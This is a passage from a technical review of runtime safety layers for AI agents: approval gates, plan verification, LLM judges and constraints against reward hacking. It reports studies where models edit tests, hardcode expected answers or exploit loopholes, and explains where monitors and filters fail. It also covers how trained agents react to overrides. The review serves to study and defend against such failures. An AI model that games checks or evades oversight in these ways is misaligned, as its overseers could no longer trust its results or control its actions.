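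When one agent passes work to another, the second acts only with the permissions that every party in the chain has. If an employee may spend €100,000 and the purchasing agent €20,000, an order the employee places through that agent can be at most €20,000.

### When the manager is busy

A rule that sends orders to a person works only if the person has time. Besanson models the managers as a queue. With $c$ managers who each handle $\mu$ cases a minute, and $\lambda$ new cases a minute, the average wait is

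$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that all managers are busy when a case arrives. In the simulation, two managers take six minutes per case on average and are busy 42 per cent of the time. This corresponds to about 8.4 cases an hour and an average wait of 1.3 minutes. If the number of cases doubles, the average wait rises to about 14 minutes, longer than the 10-minute deadline, and the router denies many orders simply because nobody has looked at them.

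The deadline may be too short even without a queue. The model assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones, so that 19 per cent of cases take a manager more than 10 minutes. If the deadline includes the time for the decision, the router would deny those orders while a manager was still reading them.

### Why a large penalty may not be enough

The company could instead give the agent a large penalty for each violation. Besanson constructs a small counterexample to this idea. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. The risky action earns a gain $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and breaks a hard rule with probability $\varepsilon$, at a penalty of $M$. Its expected reward is

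$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M$$

which is greater than 0 whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

If the gain is 100 points and the penalty is 50,000, the agent takes the risky action whenever the chance of a violation is below 0.2 per cent. Raising the penalty to 200,000 lowers this limit to 0.05 per cent, but an action with a risk of 0.02 per cent is still worth taking. With any finite penalty, some risk is small enough for the agent to accept, even though the rule forbids all violations.

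The argument assumes that the designer chooses the penalty without knowing the risk. If the risk is known to be 0.1 per cent, a penalty of 100,000 is enough. A penalty can also work when a violation is certain, as with an order above €50,000 that nobody has approved. The agent gains nothing if the penalty exceeds the order's value.

A constraint with a violation budget of zero rules out the risky action. But because a gate can't identify beforehand which attempts will go wrong, it has to block every attempt, including the 99.9 per cent or so that would have produced the gain.

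### The purchasing simulation

Besanson tested the design on simulated batches of 1,000 orders, with 50 random seeds. The median order was about €4,900, and 13.5 per cent came from new suppliers. Large orders needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and spending over 24 hours was supposed to stay below €475,000. Besanson set the agent's reward to the total amount spent to give it an incentive to break these rules.

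The comparison included four simpler systems. One audits orders only afterwards, one filters the agent's text, and one applies a fixed check to large orders. The fourth, "policy as code", uses a general rule engine for large orders and new suppliers. The table gives averages per 1,000 orders.

| System | Large orders without approval | Overages of the spending limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person |
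|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Text filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed check | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy as code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC and the two systems above it in the table let no large order through without approval. This result follows from the set-up, because the rule was exact and the gate always ran. SARC also had 89.5 per cent fewer overages than policy as code, because only SARC had a rule to slow the agent down after it reached the limit. Besanson expects that the rule engine would do about as well with the same rule.

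The results don't include how much money the agent spent, so they don't show how much slowing it down reduced its spending. The reduction may have been large. The average order in this distribution is about €10,000, so 1,000 orders total roughly €10 million, about twenty times the limit. The simpler systems probably reached €475,000 after about 50 orders and exceeded it with nearly every later order. A system can avoid most of those overages only by delaying or refusing a great deal of business.

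SARC also sent 26 more cases to a person than policy as code did, roughly the number of large orders. The rule engine probably refused the large orders, whereas SARC let a manager decide. At six minutes each, reviewing 160 cases per 1,000 orders takes 16 hours.

In a second test, Besanson made the approval rule unreliable. The gate sometimes failed to detect a large order, and sometimes detected one but did not stop it.

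| Rule misses | Enforcement fails | Large orders executed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.66 |

Even the worst case is far below the 26.8 violations under an audit afterwards. Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the layer rather than on how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule. But the figures fit a simple product of the two:

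$$\text{violations} \approx n\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon_{\text{rule}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{enforce}})\right]$$

With $n = 26.8$ large orders and error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, this gives 3.9 expected violations. A company with twice as many large orders should therefore expect about twice as many violations. The test couldn't show this because it varied only the error rates and kept the mix of orders fixed. The errors were also random, which is the mildest case.

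### What the trace checker can certify

SARC logs every action, and a separate program compares the log with the rules. For each entry, the program asks four questions:

1. Did the layer evaluate every rule that applied?
2. Did it do so at a checkpoint suited to the rule's class?
3. Did each rule that triggered lead to the declared response?
4. Does the entry name the person and the agents behind the action, with authority to take it?

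The checker makes about one comparison per entry for each rule, so 1,000 orders and four rules need about 4,000 comparisons. It needs only the two files, so an outside inspector could run it without a language model or access to the agent.

A clean result shows only that the log is consistent with the rules. None of the four questions tests whether the layer evaluated a rule correctly, so if a faulty gate records a €62,000 order as below the threshold, the entry passes. The checker could catch this error by reapplying the rule to the logged amount. A call that bypasses the layer leaves no entry, so engineers have to inspect the software separately for paths that allow this. If someone typed €500,000 instead of €50,000 into the rule, a log that matches the mistaken rule will still pass.

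The checker found no discrepancies in any of the 50 simulated logs. This is weak evidence that it works, because the software that wrote the logs was built to follow the same rules. Planting known errors in the logs and counting how many the checker finds would be a better test.

An agent can also follow every rule and fail to do its job. Ng and colleagues propose that the layer should accept a task as finished only when a program can check the result without relying on the agent's own report. For a software fix, the program reruns the tests. For the laptop order, it could look up the order number in the purchasing system and check the supplier and the amount. Only two of the 12 public agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined documented such a check.

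### Checking the plan before the first call

A gate that blocks individual calls can leave a task half finished. For example, an agent may have already cancelled a customer's old flight when the gate blocks the booking of the new one. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by checking a complete plan before the agent calls any tool.

The agent writes its plan as a flowchart in a small programming language. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the rules. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. The plan looks up the booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. A rule requires the agent to check first whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so the proof fails, and the agent gets an error message and tries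 again. If eight retries fail, it proceeds with the best plan it has.

The plan guides the agent but doesn't bind it, and a monitor checks every call against the rules as it comes. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call and gives the reason. The plan shows the missing step, so the agent can check the flight and then cancel. (A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan.)

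He et al. tested Soteria on 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and on 43 tasks with files and terminals. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Each cell shows the success rate of the best of four alternatives, followed by Soteria's. The alternatives are an agent without a safety layer, a language-model judge and two rule-based monitors.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Files and terminals |
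|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

On average, Soteria's success rate is 1.7 times that of the best alternative, and it broke no rules. The second result is almost true by definition, because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules that He and colleagues used to count them. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

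The success rate rose for at least two reasons. One is that completed tasks no longer include violations. When He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time for GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, proving the plan raised success only from 44 to 46 per cent, reusable sub-plans raised it to 50, and the monitor raised it to 60. The other reason is that the plan guides the model. Without a safety layer, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the facts for a shop task and then passed the customer to a human, but it made the required change itself when a plan named the next call.

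Soteria's margin over other monitors may be smaller than it appears in the table. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three retries for each plan. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and the best rule-based monitor 48.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. If violations are ignored, Opus completed 30 per cent of the file tasks without a safety layer, compared with 19 per cent under Soteria. Some of those tasks may be hard to complete without breaking the rules.

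Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 without a safety layer to $0.80, because the agent makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the file tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What a gate cannot enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate, even one that never makes a mistake. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that must decide on each call before it takes effect and may not interfere with an agent that is following the rules. Such a gate can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a specific action that the gate can recognise from its records. A spending cap meets this condition because one particular payment takes the total over the limit. A rule against sending anything after the user withdraws access also meets it.

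If a rule says that every payment must later be confirmed, the gate has to decide whether to allow a payment before it can know whether the agent will confirm it. If the gate allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. Refusing all payments would prevent this, but it would also stop agents that do confirm.

A company can often avoid the problem by changing the procedure, either requiring confirmation before payment or holding the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives. Soteria partly handles follow-up steps, such as reading a file back after writing it. It proves that every successful path in the plan includes the step and checks at the end that the agent took it. But if the agent stops early or the file server fails, the step remains undone.

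Ray also asks whether a program can tell in advance if a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can do this for caps that only count upwards, but no program can do it in every case for a rule language with two counters that can go both up and down.

### How reliable language-model judges are

Other rules depend on meaning, such as "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient". A simple comparison can't determine whether a text contains personal data, so designers often use a second language model to check. Besanson advises against this at runtime because the second model is slow and can be as unpredictable as the one it checks.

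Ray tested 23 such judges on 97 legitimate and 35 unauthorised requests. Each judge scored the risk of every request from 0 to 100. In random pairs of one legitimate and one unauthorised request, the judges scored the unauthorised one higher 66 to 86 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

A gate's usefulness depends on how many legitimate requests it blocks to catch unauthorised ones. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, ranked 81 per cent of pairs correctly. When Ray set its threshold to miss at most 10 per cent of unauthorised requests, the model missed 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate ones. This was partly because the method had only 17 or 18 unauthorised requests for setting the threshold, so it had to use the lowest score among them. For a target of 5 per cent, it had too few examples to set any threshold and blocked every request.

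Longer tasks need far more data. If an agent may make 20 risky calls and the chance of missing any of them must stay below 10 per cent, the simplest method allows a miss rate of 0.5 per cent per call. At that rate, the gate can't let anything through without at least 199 examples of violations.

Judges did much better on 60 hand-written tool calls, where the violations were more explicit. A model with 7 billion parameters missed 6 per cent of violations and blocked 3 per cent of permitted calls. Ray also tested whether judges take context into account by showing three judges pairs of identical calls, one following a user's request and the other following an instruction in an untrusted document. The 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the rest, and the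 smallest model never distinguished between them.

Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so even an accurate measurement on stored examples doesn't determine how well a gate will work. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically until a call is blocked. One then stops and the other may propose a new violation, so only a test with the gate switched on can tell them apart.

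## When a constraint can make up for a wrong objective

An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward or a missing rule in its environment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), designers generally have to revise a flawed reward, whereas a missing rule calls for a constraint. But a designer who can't measure the true objective may have no better reward, so it matters how far a constraint can compensate for the flawed one. Two studies from 2026 test this in settings where the researchers can tell the true objective from the proxy. One uses a cost signal that measures the gap between them exactly, while the other uses a filter that makes mistakes as the constraint.

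### Hiding dirt from a sensor

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulates a cleaning robot on a floor of 25 tiles. Four tiles are dirty and one holds a bin. At each of 40 steps, the robot can move one tile, use its vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt on its tile. It can carry only one unit of dirt and must empty itself at the bin before picking up another.

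A cheap sensor counts the tiles that don't look dirty, including those under a rug. The robot earns a point whenever this count goes up by one, so it earns the same point for covering dirt with a rug as for picking it up. The true objective is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin. The robot can hide a unit in one action, but it has to cross the floor to deliver one to the bin.

Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered every dirty tile reached a sensor reading of 24.0 but delivered nothing. An honest policy reached a nearly identical reading of 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average.

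### Why the gap equals the cost

Osei defines a cost of one point for every rug, plus one point if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt then contributes as follows:

| What the robot does with a unit | Proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

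In every row, the proxy reward is the sum of the other two columns. Adding up the four units gives the same relation for the whole episode:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below some number $K$, it follows that

$$\text{true} = \text{proxy} - \text{cost} \ge \text{proxy} - K$$

This holds in every episode, not just on average. A robot that earns 4 proxy points under a cap of 1 must have delivered at least 3 units.

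The identity depends on the robot's small capacity. A robot that could end the episode carrying three units would earn 3 proxy points at a cost of 1 without making any deliveries, so the identity would no longer hold. Osei accepts that other environments would need a different argument.

### What training with a penalty achieved

The experiment did not test the hard cap. Osei instead subtracted a multiple $\lambda$ of the cost from the reward during training. Leaving aside discounting and a small bonus that guides the robot towards dirt and the bin, the identity shows what this does:

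$$\text{proxy} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost} = \text{true} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{cost}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, a rug is worth as much as a delivery. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot trains on the true objective. Osei used $\lambda = 2$, so the robot loses a point for every rug. The penalty works by correcting the objective, because anyone who can measure the proxy and the cost can subtract the cost from the proxy to get the true reward, even though the robot never receives that reward as a signal.

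| | Proxy reward only | With penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Rugs used | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The second robot also learned from 20 demonstrations by an honest policy, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level. With the penalty, the robot gained nothing by hiding dirt, but it apparently still needed the demonstrations to keep delivering. Osei reports no run with demonstrations but without the penalty, so the table can't separate their effects. Its results also come from a single floor layout.

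Osei writes that the second robot no longer abandoned any dirt, but the reported totals contradict this. It earned 3 proxy points with 2 deliveries and no rugs, at a cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode with a unit on board. Discounting may be part of the reason. Rewards lose 5 per cent of their value per step, and a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for slightly less than the single point for picking up the dirt. (The first robot's figures don't quite fit either. The sensor starts at 20, so a reading of 23 means a gain of 3, but Osei gives its gain as 2.)

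### Banning rugs at run time

A runtime layer could stop the first robot's exploit by masking the rug action. The only cost left is the possible point for dirt on board at the end, so $K$ is 1. All of these outcomes satisfy the bound:

| What the robot does under the ban | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up one unit and keeps it | 1 | 0 |
| Delivers three units and keeps the fourth | 4 | 3 |
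| Delivers all four | 4 | 4 |

The bound limits the difference between the two rewards, not the amount of dirt left on the floor, so a robot that stands still for 40 steps satisfies it.

Applying the ban to the robot that trained on the proxy alone would probably lead to one of the outcomes in the first two rows. The robot's deliveries stayed near zero throughout training, so it has had little chance to learn that emptying itself at the bin is useful. Without the rug action, it takes whichever action it ranks next. That may be picking up a unit, which also earns a point but leaves no room for another.

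Retraining the robot with the ban in place might work better. Because it can carry only one unit at a time, it must visit the bin before it can earn another point, so the proxy indirectly rewards the first three deliveries but not the fourth. A robot with room for four units could collect all four points without visiting the bin, and the ban on rugs would not make the building any cleaner. Even the small robot would have to discover the sequence of finding, carrying and emptying by chance, which is why Osei added demonstrations.

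A cap of zero is harder to enforce, because carrying dirt becomes a violation only when time runs out. Ray's rule that every payment must later be confirmed has the same problem. A gate can't check at pickup whether a delivery will follow. The layer could take over when just enough steps remain and drive the robot to the bin, which is never more than eight moves away. This would guarantee the delivery, but the fallback controller would do the part of the job the robot hadn't learned.

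### Unsafe outputs that pass a filter

A program can recognise the rug action without error, but many other limits depend on a learned filter. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026) analyses a system that draws $N$ candidate answers from a language model, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Both the filter and the reward score are learned, and both make mistakes.

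The failure has two stages. *Contamination* is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. *Amplification* is the further increase in risk from picking the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose 1 per cent of the model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe answer. A single such answer among the candidates is enough to win, so the chance of an unsafe choice is at least

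$$1 - 0.99^N$$

| Candidates | Chance of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A better filter only postpones the problem. If it lets through one such answer in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the chance that at least one gets through still reaches 95 per cent with about 3,000 candidates.

The unsafe answers don't need to score higher on average. In a simulation, 39 per cent of candidate answers were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe answers had a true value of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward score was the true value plus random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Unsafe answers therefore usually scored low but occasionally extremely high.

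With one candidate, 2.3 per cent of the chosen answers were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96 per cent were unsafe, and the average true value had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. When safe and unsafe answers were given the same error of 0.2, the rate of unsafe choices fell to zero by 32 candidates. More search is therefore harmful only if the reward score's largest errors favour unsafe answers.

The effect was smaller with real language models. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 714 prompts that ask for harmful content and sampled 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the winner was unsafe. With more candidates, the share of unsafe winners rose from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent. In most of these cases, safe answers had also passed the filter but scored lower. Unsafe winners with no safe alternative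 made up only 1.6 per cent of choices.

With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share of unsafe winners fell to 6.8 per cent. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers. An operator who knows only the filter's error rate therefore can't predict whether more search will make the system safer or more dangerous. All these rates also depend on the classifier that judged the winners, which can be wrong.

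### Staying close to a reference distribution

One partial remedy is to limit how strongly the reward score influences the choice. The reference distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probability of each answer if the system picks at random among those that pass the filter. If $\pi$ is the distribution of the answers it actually returns, the distance between the two is

$$D = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

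With $\kappa$ for the contamination, the researchers prove that

$$P(\text{unsafe choice}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{D\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this bound, so searching through more of them can't push the risk above it as long as $D$ stays limited. The method caps extreme scores and then picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. In the simulation, 1 in 40 of the answers that passed was unsafe and $D$ was at most 4, so the bound is 34 per cent. The measured rate of unsafe choices never exceeded 2.4 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for always taking the top-scoring answer.

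The method can't remove unsafe answers already in the reference distribution. It can also do worse than simply choosing the top-scoring answer when the reward model happens to rank safe answers highest. With the Skywork reward model and 256 candidates, 8.7 per cent of the method's choices were unsafe, compared with 6.8 per cent of the top-scoring answers.

Distance from the reference is also a poor guide to which of two changes is more dangerous. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with three equally likely answers. All are worthless, but a faulty scorer awards a point to the second. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the system far from the reference, but it then earns the undeserved point less often. A much smaller change, to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, makes it earn the point more often. Staying close to the reference helps most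 when the scorer fails only for unusual behaviour.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso find a related limit for training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies a common penalty on how far a language model moves from its earlier version. The penalty works as intended if large errors in the reward are rare enough. If extreme errors are more common, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the earlier model. Large errors seemed rare enough in the reward models they tested, but may not be in rewards from other sources.

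Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for agents that train near a reference policy, such as a previous controller. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the reference policy. Both are on a scale where their standard deviation is 1 under that policy, and the reference policy's average proxy reward is 0. If $p$ is the new policy's average proxy reward and $D$ is the distance between the situations and actions that the two policies produce, then

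$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - p^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, $p = 1$ and $D = 2$, the new policy is better than the old one by at least 0.2. If it reaches the same proxy reward at a distance of 5, the lower bound is −0.4, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes. If an old cleaning robot always delivered its dirt and never used a rug, its records would show a strong correlation between the sensor reading and real cleaning, but they would contain no evidence about rugs. A designer would have to rule out such actions separately, for example with a runtime mask.

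### Covering the whole gap

A constraint has to cover every way in which the agent can raise the proxy without serving the true objective, because the agent can switch to any that it leaves open. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an experiment with a language model that had already learned to exploit its reward. The researchers blocked two of the three known families of exploits and continued training. The model's cheating then concentrated on whichever family still earned reward.

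*ImpossibleBench* (2025) shows the same problem with file permissions, which are a real runtime constraint. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so models can pass only by cheating. Making the test files read-only stopped models from editing them and preserved performance on ordinary tasks, but models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks, where models use the tests legitimately.

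Adding rules one at a time may not make up for a wrong objective either. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), language models looked for loopholes in simulated rule systems, including ones for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. After each exploit, the simulation added a rule against it. Over 100 rounds, the models kept finding loopholes, and many later exploits used the old mechanism while complying with the wording of the new rule. Similarly, a ban on "rugs" would still allow a cleaning robot to use a tablecloth.

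*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It proves that if the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case of a reward that rates every policy the same. Masking an action doesn't change this, because the theorem also applies to the smaller environment that remains. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a second theorem, which shows that if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a useful unhackable proxy that isn't a copy of the true reward.

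A designer can often accept a hackable proxy, provided that the allowed policy with the highest proxy reward is also a good one. The heated building at the start of this report met this condition with a lower limit of 2 kW but not with one of 1 kW, because the agent never heated more than the limit required. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this result. If a proxy leaves out something that people value and the agent's optimisation converges, the agent reduces the omitted quantity to the lowest level it can reach. When there is a floor on that quantity, people get only as much as the floor guarantees, so the designer has to set it at an acceptable level. The energy-market planner's loose upper limits failed in the same way, because they let the agents back nearly as much false energy as before.

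### A reason left to do the task

Even a constraint that covers every difference between the specified objective and the intended one only blocks the exploit. To learn the intended task, the agent also needs a reward for it and a realistic chance of discovering how to earn that reward.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of stopping an exploit and also measures performance on the real task. A language model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5, 7 and a target of 26, for instance, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file tests it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, but the model can edit both files, so it can also earn the reward by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything.

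The model first learned from about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 per cent cheated. After reinforcement learning on the proxy, it cheated in 96 per cent of its final answers. Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training with different countermeasures, all of which brought cheating below 20 per cent:

| Countermeasure | What happened to correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to alter the tests | Fell to zero |
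| Milder instruction | Settled near 40% |
| Penalty for cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the cheating examples beforehand | Reached about 78% |

Under the strict instruction, the model gave up the exploit and the task along with it. The penalty worked better, probably because an honest solution still earned the full reward. With a penalty of $p$, the reward follows the same pattern as the cleaning robot's:

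$$\text{reward} = \text{true} + (1-p)\cdot\text{cheating}$$

Here "cheating" is 1 if the model passed the test without solving the problem. The largest penalty in the experiment was 0.75, so a successful cheat still earned 0.25, more than an honest attempt that failed.

Khalifa and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't require anyone to check the arithmetic. A program only has to compare the files before and after, since every way of cheating in this environment involves editing them. A constraint works best in cases like this, where the exploit is easier to detect than the true objective is to measure. But the penalty depends on knowing every exploit in advance. A model that found a way to pass without changing the protected parts of the files would escape it.

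*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) builds both requirements into its tasks. Each task has at least one permitted way to reach the goal and at least one forbidden way that earns more reward than any permitted one. In one example, a language-model agent completes computing jobs partly through an outside service, and its instructions limit how many requests it may send. The reward measures genuine work but doesn't penalize requests over the limit.

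Shen adds a fixed penalty for any run that contains a violation. If the best permitted run earns $V_c$ and the best forbidden run earns $V_s$, the permitted run becomes the better choice when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

For example, if the permitted run earns 0.7 and the forbidden one 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. This doesn't conflict with Besanson's argument that finite penalties can't generally replace a hard constraint, which concerns violations that happen only with a small probability. Shen trained a small model with and without a penalty of 1 and tested each version 48 times:

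| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke a rule and earned more than any permitted run | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Average amount of real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Training on the task reward alone produced more real work, mostly by breaking the limit. With the penalty, the agent did slightly more work than before training and rarely broke the limit. When the instructions allowed more requests, it sent more. In one pair of runs, it sent 9 requests under the lower limit and 17 under the higher one, and its work rose from 0.708 to 1.000. A policy that had only learned to avoid the outside service would not have made this gain.

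An agent can learn the violation even when the reward is wrong in only some of the training tasks. After longer training, the agent without a penalty took profitable forbidden routes in 97.9 per cent of its test runs on this task, even though only a quarter of the training tasks had such a route.

The agent with the penalty still broke the rule in 4 of its 48 runs, but none of these violations earned more than the best permitted run. They were probably mistakes rather than exploits, and a larger penalty might not have prevented them. A gate that counts requests and refuses the first one over the limit would have stopped them all. The agent would still have had a reason to continue within the limit, because the reward measures real work.

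## What agents learn when their actions are overridden

A designer can add a safety layer after training, as in the energy market, or include it from the start. If the layer is there during training, the agent learns from outcomes that the layer has altered.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared training with and without a safety layer on a simulated drone that has to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The course reaches slightly beyond the permitted space, and a perfect flight would earn 250 points. Agents trained without the layer, and without any penalty for breaking limits, averaged 222 points when they flew without it but 200 when the researchers switched it on. Agents trained with the layer averaged up to 214 points with it on. They broke a limit in 0.2 per cent of training steps, compared with 83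 per cent for the agents trained without it.

On a real drone, training with the safety layer active raised the average score from 264 to 316, out of a maximum of 375. But training without the layer and with a simple penalty for breaking limits raised it to 312. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the agent information about the limits in any form.

An agent that trains behind a safety layer can come to rely on it, or learn to avoid the situations in which it intervenes. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the designer records the action the agent proposed or the one the layer substituted.

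### A decision process with modified actions

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the policy picks. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. They add a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. Without a layer, $P_A$ is simply the policy's own probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. With a mask, it is zero for forbidden actions and a rescaled probability for the rest.

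The function depends on the whole policy, not just one proposed action, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act, or a worn motor that sometimes fails to respond.

### Why some learners ignore the override

Suppose a delivery robot can take the road, which earns 6 points, or a shortcut across a lawn, which earns 10. A gardener stops the robot at the edge of the lawn nine times out of ten, in which case it earns nothing.

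Q-learning keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, it moves the entry for the executed action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. When the gardener stops the robot, the algorithm updates the entry for "stop". The entry for "cross" stays at 10, because it changes only when the robot gets across. The maximum then values the edge of the lawn at 10, the best entry there, even though the gardener rarely allows that action. With no discounting, 10 beats 6, so the robot heads for the lawn every time and earns 1 point on average.

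An evolution strategy maximises reward directly by trying many variants of a policy and keeping those with the highest total reward. Policies that choose the lawn average 1 point and those that choose the road earn 6, so the strategy settles on the road without needing any information about the gardener.

Sarsa, another table-based algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. Normally this is the action that the policy picks and the environment executes. Once these can differ, there are two versions of the algorithm:

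- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the policy picks. At the edge of the lawn this is "cross", worth 10, so the robot chooses the lawn.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the executed action, which is "stop" nine times out of ten. The edge of the lawn is then worth 1, so the robot takes the road. If it ends up at the lawn anyway, it still tries to cross, because the entry for "cross" is 10.

The four learners therefore have different incentives:

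| Learner | Accounts for overrides in later steps | Accounts for an override of the current action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Direct reward maximisation | Yes | Yes |

An agent that accounts for later overrides has an incentive to prefer states where those overrides reduce its return less. If it also accounts for overrides of its current action, it has an incentive to choose a policy that doesn't trigger them.

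Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, as long as every action keeps being executed in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, which is not always the case.

Q-learning is guaranteed to learn the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A permanent ban breaks this condition, as Chen (2023) points out in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*. If the gardener stops the robot every time it tries to cross the lawn, the robot never learns what crossing earns, and the value in its table stays where it started. With a starting value of 0, the robot takes the road. With a starting value of 20, it keeps heading for the lawn forever. Chen suggests bans that depend on how the agent reached a state. For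 example, a robot with a faulty motor might be forbidden to turn right twice in a row. It can still try a right turn at any junction it can reach without having just turned right.

### Interruptions and off switches

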